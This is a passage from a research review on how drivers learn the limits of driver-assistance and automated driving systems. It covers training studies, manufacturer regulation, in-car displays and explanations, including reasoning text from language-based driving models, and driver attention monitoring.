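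In 2019, Forster and colleagues compared an owner's manual with an interactive tutorial. In *Teaching Drivers about ADAS using Spoken Dialogue*, a paper on advanced driver assistance systems (ADAS), Rukonić, Pungu Mwange and Kieffer report that people who received either one operated the automation better than people who had received only generic information, and that the manual and tutorial groups were equally satisfied. This suggests that some specific instruction is better than none, and that the format may matter less.

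Noble and colleagues, whose 2019 study DeGuzman summarises, also found little difference between formats. Drivers who watched videos on the in-car screen knew no more about the car's limitations than those who read the manual, and spent about as much time looking away from the road. Videos may still make people feel better informed. In *Consumer Driving Automation System Education*, participants who received multimedia training felt more familiar with the technology than those who had only the manual, and found the videos easier to understand.

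These comparisons may underestimate the advantage of videos over manuals in everyday life. Participants in an experiment read the manual because a researcher asks them to, whereas many owners never open theirs. A video could therefore teach more owners even if each viewer learns no more than someone who reads the manual.

Singer and Jenness also tested demonstrations, in which a researcher drove some participants three miles along a motorway and back while showing them how to use the system. These participants found their training more useful for learning to switch the system on than those who watched a video did. But only 70% knew that the car had to be on a limited-access highway before it would steer, compared with 97% of those who had the booklet or the video. The demonstration group also kept their feet away from the pedals for longer and were the least likely to retake the wheel within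 4 seconds. Riding in a car that drove well may have reassured them enough to outweigh the warnings.

### Turning knowledge into decisions

A driver who knows how a system works still has to apply that knowledge to the traffic ahead. In 2019, Boelhouwer and colleagues explained to people with no experience of driver assistance how the sensors worked and how far away they could detect objects. DeGuzman reports that these people were no better at deciding when to take over than people who were told nothing about the system. Boelhouwer's team thought the participants had struggled to remember the facts and apply them in quickly changing situations. A driver who knows a radar's range, for instance, can't tell from that alone whether the car has detected the motorcycle in front.

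The same group then tried giving drivers advice during the drive. In *Supporting Drivers of Partially Automated Cars Through an Adaptive Digital In-Car Tutor*, Boelhouwer, van den Beukel and colleagues (2020) compared a prototype tutor with an information brochure over three simulator sessions. Participants had to use the automation when they thought it was safe and switch it off when it was not.

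The tutor was active only in the first session, when its users made better decisions about the automation and took over from it better than the brochure group did. In all three sessions, they were also less likely to rely on the automation inappropriately, but by the last session they showed some signs of trusting it too little.

This is encouraging evidence that people can learn when to rely on a system and retain some of what they learn. It also fits Bainbridge's view that lessons work poorly without practice. But tutor users also received their advice at a different time and in a different form from the brochure group, so the study does not show which difference helped.

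Rukonić and colleagues tested a spoken tutor while researchers secretly chose its replies. They refined the design over four rounds of six participants, too few to measure how well it taught. They concluded that drivers would adopt the tutor only if they clearly understood what it was meant to teach.

### Messages about limitations at Levels 3 and 4

Manser, Campbell and colleagues, in *Role of System Status Information in the Development of Trust*, looked at whether people would learn a system's limits if the car pointed them out. They had 48 people use simulated Level 3 and Level 4 systems, twice each. Everyone saw an icon that showed whether the system was on. For half of them, the icon also flashed yellow and the car beeped when the system had difficulty, for example with faded lane markings or a motorcycle ahead.

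An introductory video and instructions raised the average score on a test of mental models from 43.5% to 60.7%. Messages about limitations made no measurable difference to scores or trust. With only 24 people in each group, the researchers could have missed a modest benefit. The messages also indicated that something was wrong but required no action, so participants may have had little reason to remember them.

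After using each system twice, participants understood the Level 4 system better than the Level 3 one, with average scores of 73.8% and 58.0%. Their trust in the Level 3 system had also fallen since their first drive with it.

This suggests that a more capable system is not necessarily harder to understand. The two systems had the same controls and worked on the same kind of road, but the Level 3 car wobbled where lane markings were poor and followed motorcycles too closely. The Level 4 car handled both situations, so its drivers had fewer exceptions to learn. The result does not show whether this would hold if the extra capability came with extra modes, and neither system was a real product.

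### Teaching the limits or the driver's responsibility

In *Drivers don't need to learn all ADAS limitations*, DeGuzman and Donmez (2022) argue that drivers may not need to know where a system fails if they watch the road as carefully as they would without it. Their reasons are partly practical. Manuals list more limitations than most people can remember, drivers forget the ones they never encounter, and nobody requires owners to take a course. A short lesson therefore has to leave out most limitations.

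DeGuzman and Donmez made two videos about adaptive cruise control and lane keeping, each about eight minutes long. One listed 20 situations in which the cruise control might not work and 21 in which the lane keeping might not. The other covered only two, a slower vehicle cutting in and a stretch of road with missing lane markings. It showed each situation twice, first with a driver who looked at a phone and crashed, then with one who watched the road and intervened.

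The researchers analysed the answers of 61 people, about half of whom had used both systems at least five times. Before the video, just after it and at least four weeks later, participants watched 16 dashcam clips and said what they would do if they were using the systems. They would have needed to take over in half of the clips.

The two groups were about equally good at telling when to intervene and at identifying the systems' limitations. People with no previous experience became better at judging the clips after either video, and the improvement remained at the follow-up. Experienced users did not clearly improve. The researchers did not test knowledge of limitations before the videos, so it is unclear whether either video improved it.

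The list of limitations made people more cautious in general. Just after watching it, they were more likely to say that the systems would fail and that they would take over, whether or not they needed to. This difference between the groups had faded by the follow-up. Those who watched the list also trusted the systems less than the other group did in situations that the systems could handle.

Of the newcomers who had seen the list, 44% were less interested in using the systems afterwards, compared with 13% in each of the other groups. However, statistical tests found no clear link between interest and the type of video. One newcomer said there were "just too many negative possibilities". If the systems prevent crashes, discouraging people from using them could lead to more crashes.

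Neither video reliably persuaded people to avoid distractions. In interviews, 31% of participants said they would do fewer distracting things while using the systems, but nine people said they would do more. Two who had seen the list reasoned that they could relax in situations not on it, which is dangerous if the list is incomplete.

The study found few differences between the videos, but that does not prove they work equally well. It also measured what people said they would do rather than what they did. DeGuzman therefore tested the videos on 40 people in a simulator, in an experiment later published as *Training benefits driver behaviour while using automation with an attention monitoring system* (2024). Thirteen people watched each video and 14 watched neither. All of them had a distracting task to do on a screen, and an alert that came on when they looked away from the road for about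 three seconds. Each participant faced eight situations, including four in which they had to act to avoid a crash.

| Compared with no training | Responsibility video | Limitations video |
|---|---|---|
| Long glances at the task before any sign of trouble | 75% fewer | No clear difference |
| How soon drivers took over, when they did | Sooner | No clear benefit |
| Likelihood of taking over | No clear difference | No clear difference |
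| Smallest gap to the vehicle ahead | No clear difference | No clear difference |
| Knowledge of limitations | No clear difference | No clear difference |

The responsibility group also made 65% fewer long glances than the limitations group, but this estimate is very imprecise (95% confidence interval 4% to 87%). Their gaps to the vehicle ahead were not clearly larger, so the experiment does not show that the video would prevent crashes.

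The result still matters for step (b), the claim that poor understanding changes how drivers behave. The responsibility group supervised the car more closely without knowing measurably more about its limits. Poor supervision therefore has causes besides lack of knowledge, and there are ways to improve it other than teaching people more facts.

The limitations video did not clearly teach the limits, so the experiment does not show that knowing them is useless. In the Iowa simulator study by Gaspar and colleagues, drivers who knew the limits well left more room when the cruise control did not respond to an obstacle. Reciting 41 limitations in a few minutes may be a poor way to teach them.

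### The difficulty of constant attention

Teaching drivers that they are responsible spares them a hard memory task, but it requires them to keep watching, which Bainbridge thought people could not do for long. In DeGuzman's simulator, the situations came about three minutes apart on average, so participants never had to stay alert for long with nothing happening. They also drove soon after watching the video. An owner may have to stay alert through months without a failure, long after any lesson.

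Most drivers may already know that they are responsible. Nearly all of Singer and Jenness's participants knew this, yet some took more than 5 seconds to retake the wheel. DeGuzman's video may have worked because it showed the consequences of looking at a phone, rather than because it gave people new information. If so, its effect could fade as drivers repeatedly look away without crashing.

In the Volvo test-track experiments, some trained drivers crashed even though they were watching the road, apparently because they expected the car to act. A driver who knew that the car would not brake for a rubbish bag, and remembered this in time, would have had less reason to wait for it to act.

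Knowing a few important limits could also help drivers manage their attention. Nobody can concentrate equally hard for a whole journey, but a driver who knows that lane centring often fails on hills can be especially careful there. However, the driver might then relax too much elsewhere, like the two participants who treated unlisted situations as safe.

DeGuzman suggests combining the two kinds of lesson, teaching responsibility first and adding some information about limitations. In a simulator study by Zheng and colleagues, which DeGuzman summarises, drivers used adaptive cruise control more when their training covered both subjects than when it covered only how the system worked and its limitations. This suggests that explaining the driver's role may make people less likely to be discouraged by a list of limitations, although greater use is not necessarily safer. To find out whether the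 combination improves safety, researchers would need to observe people on long, uneventful drives several weeks after the lesson.

Training also helps only drivers who take it. In *Driving with Partial Driving Automation Systems* (2025), the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety examined whether drivers would voluntarily use training offered during a drive. The training started only in light traffic at places the researchers considered safe, and they did not test whether the training worked. In *Consumer Education and Training for Vehicle Automation* (2026), the foundation describes education as only one way to get people to use the technology appropriately.

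### What manufacturers must tell drivers

Governments have mostly regulated manufacturers' claims rather than driver training. UN Regulation 171, which came into force in September 2024, covers the approval of "driver control assistance systems", broadly those at Level 2. It applies in the European Union and elsewhere, but the United States and China are not parties to the agreement under which it was made.

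Under the regulation, manufacturers must provide free, plain-language information, in addition to the owner's manual, about the driver's responsibilities and the system's capabilities and limits. They must not mislead customers about what a system can do or how automated it is when describing it. The car must also monitor whether the driver is engaged and warn them if not. The original text covered manoeuvres that the driver starts or confirms, and later amendments extended it to some that the car starts by itself.

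The regulation therefore calls for both kinds of content that DeGuzman and Donmez compared, but publishing information does not ensure that anyone reads or remembers it. In *Supporting Users’ Understanding of Driving Automation Systems*, Czupi and Shi (2025) point out that researchers and regulators have paid much less attention to how users learn their role than to the technical requirements.

In April 2025, China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology told carmakers not to make exaggerated or false claims about driver assistance. It also told them to make the limits of each system clear and to fulfil their duty to inform users.

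In December 2025, California's Department of Motor Vehicles found that Tesla had broken state law by marketing its cars with the terms "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability". It delayed any suspension of Tesla's licence to sell cars so that the company could make changes. In February 2026, the department announced that Tesla had stopped using "Autopilot" in its marketing in the state and would avoid a suspension. Osmonbekov reports that Tesla had already added "Supervised" to "Full Self-Driving" after the department accused it of misleading customers.

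A more accurate name may not correct drivers' expectations if the rest of the advertising still leads them to expect too much. In July 2026, Tesla posted a video of a 93-year-old woman using Full Self-Driving (Supervised) to visit her family and run errands. Singer and Jenness's participants formed their expectations from pictures and tone of voice as well as a name. Researchers could measure the effect of adding "Supervised" by repeating the IIHS survey with and without that word after "Full Self-Driving". They could also measure the effect of the advertising by showing the video to half of the people who heard each name.

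## Displays, explanations and driver monitoring

Drivers forget much of what they learn from manuals and lessons before a trip. A display can inform them during the drive, when the system is about to reach a limit. In an NHTSA study of early buyers of adaptive cruise control, only two participants understood that their own car's system did not detect stopped vehicles. Yet when the cruise control exceeded its limits in a critical situation and gave an alert, only one driver failed to respond. Drivers can therefore respond well to a limit they do not understand if the car detects it and warns them.

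### Continuous display of the car's state

An alert may leave the driver only a few seconds to react. Seppelt and Lee (2006), in *Making adaptive cruise control (ACC) limits visible*, instead tried a display that changed continuously, a yellow shape on a small dashboard screen. The shape moved down as the car got closer to the vehicle ahead, grew taller as a collision became more imminent and grew wider as the difference in speed increased. Dashed lines marked the cruise control's braking limit, about a third of the car's full braking power. If the shape crossed the lines, the driver had to brake.

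Twenty-four people drove in a simulator, either with or without the display. In heavy traffic, the vehicle ahead repeatedly braked harder than the cruise control could. Drivers without the display had five collisions and those with it had none (p = 0.025). Drivers with the display also braked more often and sooner.

The display seems to have added early interventions without removing late ones. In traffic, drivers with the display made 16 interventions that the researchers classed as safe, compared with six by drivers without it. In ten of the 16, the driver pressed the "off" button, which nobody without the display used in traffic. The two groups made similar numbers of unsafe interventions, 35 and 31.

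The display had no significant effect in rain, when the radar sometimes lost track of the vehicle ahead. The display's shape faded to grey as the rain got heavier and froze whenever the radar failed. But most drivers avoided using the cruise control in the rain and braked only 46 times in response to its failures, so the researchers could easily have missed a benefit.

The collision result is uncertain because one driver may have had several of the five collisions. Each 20-minute drive also had up to 44 failures, which gave drivers far more reason to watch the display than an owner would have. Seppelt and Lee measured how much drivers used the cruise control, but not their trust or where they looked.

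Maximum braking is an unusually easy limit to display, because engineers know the figure and the car can measure how close its braking is to it.

### Confidence and uncertainty

Many limits have no fixed threshold. A camera may detect most vehicles in fog but miss a few, so researchers have tried displaying how certain the system is. Beller, Heesen and Vollrath (2013), in *Improving the Driver-Automation Interaction*, tested a symbol of an uncertain face in a simulator while drivers were busy with other tasks. When the automation failed, drivers who had the symbol had a longer time to collision than those without it. They also had better situation awareness and knew more about the car's fallibility.

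Drivers with the symbol trusted the automation more. This extra trust may be reasonable if the symbol appears whenever the car is likely to fail, but it may be dangerous if drivers also trust the car more when it fails without showing the symbol.

*Automation Transparency*, by Kunze, Summerskill and colleagues, describes a similar study by Helldin and colleagues (2013), in which seven bars showed how uncertain the system was. Drivers who saw the bars spent longer looking away from the road and doing other tasks, yet took over faster than the comparison group. They may have used the bars to decide when it was safe to look away, which works only if the bars are accurate.

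In an experiment by Kunze and colleagues, 34 people used a simulated Level 3 car on a motorway for 20 minutes while doing a search task on a tablet. One group saw an animated heartbeat that sped up from 50 to 140 beats per minute as fog thickened. The drive ended with an alert to take over, given seven seconds before the car would hit a stopped vehicle.

| Average for each group | With the heartbeat | Without it |
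|---|---|---|
| Closest the car came to a collision | 2.77 seconds | 1.64 seconds |
| Strongest sideways acceleration | 1.64 m/s² | 2.45 m/s² |
| Time to first steering or pedal input | 2.09 seconds | 2.36 seconds |

The difference in the last row could easily be due to chance, so the heartbeat seems to have made takeovers smoother and safer without making them clearly faster. Drivers with the heartbeat had probably looked at the road more beforehand. The share of time they spent watching it rose by about 22 percentage points when the fog came, whereas the other group's attention did not change significantly. The heartbeat group's trust also fell as visibility got worse, while the other group's did not, even though they could see the fog through the windscreen.

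The heartbeat display took up about 12% of drivers' gaze before the takeover request. Drivers reported more effort and disliked having to keep checking it. Kunze and colleagues doubted that owners would keep doing so in a car that was performing safely.

The heartbeat was also perfectly accurate because the simulator set it directly from the visibility. A real car would have to estimate its uncertainty from its sensors and software, and the estimate could be wrong.

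### A picture of what the car has detected

Some cars display the vehicles and lane lines around them. *Detection of new in-path targets by drivers*, a study of cruise control for stop-and-go traffic, explains why this might help. An icon can indicate that the system is following an object, but a radar-style picture also shows where that object is. If a motorcycle cuts in and the picture still shows only the lorry ahead, the driver can tell that the car may not have detected the motorcycle.

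Carsten and Martens (2018), in a review of display design titled *How can humans understand their automated cars?*, were sceptical about Level 2 displays that picture the car's surroundings. Tesla's screen at the time showed the type of lane markings and the surrounding vehicles, including the one in front of the vehicle ahead. Carsten and Martens thought this would build trust but do less to prepare drivers to intervene. Drivers would have to look away from the road to work out what the display was missing. They considered the display more suitable for Levels 3 and 4. This was their judgement as designers, and they did not test it in an experiment.

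Simpler displays can be easy to miss. In the Volvo S90 and Mercedes E-Class that Carsten and Martens reviewed, a green steering wheel symbol turned grey when the steering assistance was switched on but not working properly. A driver who was watching the road, as instructed, might not notice the change unless there was also a sound.

### Spoken and written reasons

Drivers in the Skövde simulator followed navigation advice more often when it came with a reason. In *Why did my car just do that?*, Koo, Kwac and colleagues (2014) tested giving drivers reasons for the car's own actions. Sixty-four students at Stanford University drove a 12 km course in a simulator. They steered and controlled the speed, but the car could brake automatically for sudden obstacles, such as a jaywalker.

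About a second before the car braked, one group heard a "how" message about what the car was going to do ("Car is braking"). Another heard a "why" message ("Obstacle ahead"). A third heard both ("Car is braking due to obstacle ahead"), and a fourth heard neither.

Drivers who heard only the "how" message strayed over the edge of the road most often, 2.81 times on average, while those who heard both messages did so least often, 1.06 times on average. Adding the reason to the "how" message helped, but the reason alone made no difference compared with no message. The results therefore only partly support the statement in the paper's abstract that "why" messages led to better driving.

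Koo and colleagues suggested that the message "Car is braking" made drivers feel that the car was in charge, so they became more passive, even about steering. They also thought the message might have left drivers wondering why the car was braking. They did not test either explanation.

The driving result could also be due to chance. The researchers compared six measures of driving, including collisions, speeding and missed stop signs, and only straying off the road differed significantly. If the messages had no effect and the six measures were independent, at least one would still show a difference this strong about 6% of the time.

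According to Koo and colleagues, drivers who heard both messages felt the most negative, perhaps because they had too much to take in. The researchers say that higher scores mean more positive feelings, but in the published averages, the group they describe as the least positive scored higher than the group they describe as the most positive. They may have forgotten to reverse the scale, in which case their interpretation is right.

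Drivers who heard a reason also gave the car higher ratings on a combined measure of how intelligent, helpful, dominant and reliable it seemed. An explanation may therefore make a car seem more intelligent without changing what it can do. The experiment included no failures of the automatic braking, so it did not test whether reasons help people recognise the system's limits.

Later studies looked at requests to take over. In *Why Do I Have to Take Over Control?*, Wiehr, Hirsch and colleagues (2021) had 23 people aged 21 to 29 play a game on a tablet in a simulated car that approached roadworks. Participants preferred advance notice and a spoken explanation to a simple beep. What they preferred may differ from what makes them safer, as the students' dislike of the combined message suggests.

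False explanations could delay drivers in taking over. In Taylor, Wang and Jeon's *Reliable and transparent in-vehicle agents lead to higher behavioral trust* (2023), 30 people used a simulated Level 3 car with a voice assistant. Those whose assistant was always accurate took over driving faster than those whose assistant was accurate 67% of the time. Drivers who have heard mistakes may sensibly check the road before acting on a message. Everyone had an assistant, so the study did not test whether having one is better than having none.

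A display can also remind drivers of their role. Czupi and Shi showed videos of seven automation systems to 37 employees of a German road research institute who did not work in its automotive division. For one group, the displays used descriptive names, such as "Assisted Mode hands-off", and a short reminder, such as "Please supervise and correct". This group answered 73% of questions about the driver's role correctly, compared with 50% in a group that saw names like "Pilot Cruise" and no reminders. More than half of the first group said they had used the reminders to answer, so the test partly measured whether participants had read the reminders. The participants did not drive, and the groups did not clearly differ in knowing which activities, such as watching a film, were allowed.

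### Limits the car has not detected

These displays can report a limit only if the car detects some sign that it has reached one. If the software does not detect a stopped lorry, the display cannot show the lorry, indicate uncertainty about it or give it as a reason for braking. In the Philadelphia crash, the sensors did not register the stationary car until 0.4 seconds before impact, so a picture of detected objects could not have shown it in time.

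A clear picture might even make matters worse. In an invented example, a car approaches 10,000 blind bends, and 100 of them have a stopped vehicle just beyond them. The car detects and displays 95 of these vehicles and never displays one that isn't there.

| What the screen shows | Bends with a stopped vehicle | Bends with a clear road |
|---|---|---|
| Stopped vehicle | 95 | 0 |
| Clear road | 5 | 9,900 |

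Before the driver looks at the screen, the chance of a stopped vehicle is 1%. If the screen shows a clear road, the chance falls to about 0.05% (5 in 9,905), so the driver can reasonably feel reassured. But all five vehicles that the driver needs to brake for are at bends where the screen shows a clear road. A driver who pays less attention whenever the screen is clear will therefore be less attentive when they need to brake.

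The picture can still help drivers who check it against the road, because a vehicle missing from the picture is a warning that the system may not have detected it. But checking takes time, and a car at 70 mph travels about 31 metres every second.

Researchers are also working on displays for silent failures, in which the car gives no warning that anything is wrong. *From Awareness to Intent* (2026) aims to help drivers anticipate such failures. A display could project the car's planned path onto the windscreen. If the path ran straight through a stopped lorry, the driver could see the mistake without looking away from the road, even though the car had not detected the lorry. This would work less well when the car responds late, because the path may look the same whether or not the car plans to brake.

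### Explanations from language-based driving models

Some newer driving software generates reasons in ordinary language. A vision-language-action model is a neural network that takes in camera images, generates text about the scene and plans a path for the car. For example, it might generate text saying that a cyclist is ahead and the car should slow down, then plan a slower path. If the path depended on the text, the text could make a neural network's driving much easier to understand.

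Researchers can check this by changing the text and seeing whether the path changes. *More Than Meets the Eye?* (2025) reports that planning scores fell only slightly without the written reasoning, but sharply without information about the car's motion and route. *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* (2026) reports that altering the meaning of the reasoning in four driving models changed their paths much less than blanking out the camera images did.

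Neither comparison is conclusive. Blanking the images removes so much information that almost any other change will seem small beside it. Deleting a correct reason may make little difference if the network has already reached the same conclusion from the images.

*CausalDriveBench* (2026) inserted different written reasons, including ones for an emergency stop, a left turn and a right turn. The paths would have spread out if the text had controlled them, but they stayed close together. The paper describes the written reasoning as "functionally decorative". Ignoring a false reason may be good for safety, because a car should not brake hard on an empty road just because of a sentence. But it also makes the text a poor guide to how the network chose the path.

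Engineers are trying to link a model's stated reasoning more closely to its actions. According to *Commit2Drive* (2026), a model called Alpamayo-R1 is rewarded during training when its reasoning is consistent with its actions, and other researchers have built monitors that flag or reject mismatches while the model is running. Consistency does not prove that the reasoning caused the action, since a network could learn to write a suitable description of a path it would have chosen anyway. *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* (2026), a survey of this research, therefore calls for more tests that change the reasoning and measure the effect on driving. It also notes that long written reasoning is too slow for real-time driving. Some models keep the reasoning in internal states instead, where it is harder to check.

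Text that did not cause the car's action might still help the driver. If "slowing for the cyclist" reliably appeared before the car slowed down, the driver could use it to predict what the car would do. But even text that accurately described the network's reasoning would leave out a cyclist the network had not detected.

There is little evidence on whether such explanations help drivers predict failures. The technical studies tested models without drivers, and user studies often measure how people feel. For example, in *The Impact of Explanation Design on User Perception in Autonomous Driving Scenarios*, Jin, Fang and colleagues (2025) showed videos of automated driving to 270 people online. Some heard and read a rational or emotional explanation, and others got none. Participants rated their trust, satisfaction, emotions, perceived risk and willingness to use the car. They could have rated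 an explanation highly without being better able to predict the car's mistakes.

*When2Talk* (2026), a study of when an in-car assistant should speak, notes that people's opinions of an explanation also depend on its timing and correctness, and on how difficult the driving is. Researchers could test understanding more directly by stopping a video just before a difficult situation and asking viewers whether the car would cope. If viewers who had read the model's reasoning made better predictions, the text would be useful even if it had not caused the car's behaviour.

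### Driver monitoring

Driver monitoring is meant to keep people ready to act even if they do not understand the car's limits. Older systems mostly check the steering wheel. A torque sensor measures how hard the driver turns the wheel, so it can miss a still hand or register a weight hung on the wheel as a hand. A touch sensor can detect a still hand, but neither sensor can detect where the driver is looking. Carsten and Martens mention online videos of people getting around requests to hold the wheel.

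Camera systems usually shine infrared light on the driver's face so that they work at night. Software estimates which way the head and eyes are pointing and whether the eyelids are closing. It then uses the direction of gaze to estimate which area the driver is looking at, such as the windscreen or the central screen. Gaze is a better measure of attention than a hand on the wheel, but the software can misjudge it. In the Philadelphia crash, the system classified looking at a phone held above the steering wheel as looking at the road ahead.

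If the driver seems inattentive, the car typically shows a message, then adds a sound or vibration. If the driver still does not respond, the car may switch off the assistance or slow to a stop. UN Regulation 171 requires monitoring and warnings, but their effect depends heavily on how the software measures inattention.

In Ford's system, a brief glance at the road restarted the five-second count, so a driver could repeatedly look at a phone for 4.8 seconds and glance up for 0.2 seconds without ever getting a warning. They would be looking away 96% of the time, and at 70 mph the car would travel about 150 metres during each look at the phone. Adding up the time spent looking away, as the NTSB recommended, would detect this pattern. For example, a limit of ten seconds in any 30 would have triggered a warning for the San Antonio driver, who looked away for at least 14.

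A stricter rule would also give more warnings to drivers who were checking mirrors or looking for a junction. Drivers who found these warnings annoying might ignore them, try to defeat the system or stop using the assistance.

Experiments suggest that reminders improve attention but do not ensure a good response. Drivers in the Volvo test-track experiments watched the road more if they received reminders, but most had also received training, which may account for part of the difference. In the French hands-off trials, alerts helped only slightly. These experiments do not show how much more effective warnings are when they become stronger in stages. Stages give an inattentive driver more chances to respond, but drivers may also learn how long they can wait before the next stage.

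Drivers' beliefs about their role still matter when a car monitors them. Everyone in DeGuzman's simulator experiment had the same attention alert, yet the video about responsibility reduced long glances at the distracting task.

A camera also cannot detect what a driver expects the car to do, so a monitoring system would have classed the Volvo drivers who crashed while watching the road as attentive.

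Gaze may hint at what a driver expects. In Kunze and colleagues' experiment, people who checked the road and instruments more often tended to trust the car less. But a driver might also watch the road closely out of habit, or because the traffic is interesting, and still expect the car to brake. To distinguish these cases, the car's sensors would need to detect signs that the driver was preparing to act, such as a foot moving towards the brake as a stopped vehicle came into view. Even then, the car could warn a driver who was not preparing to brake only if it had detected the stopped vehicle.
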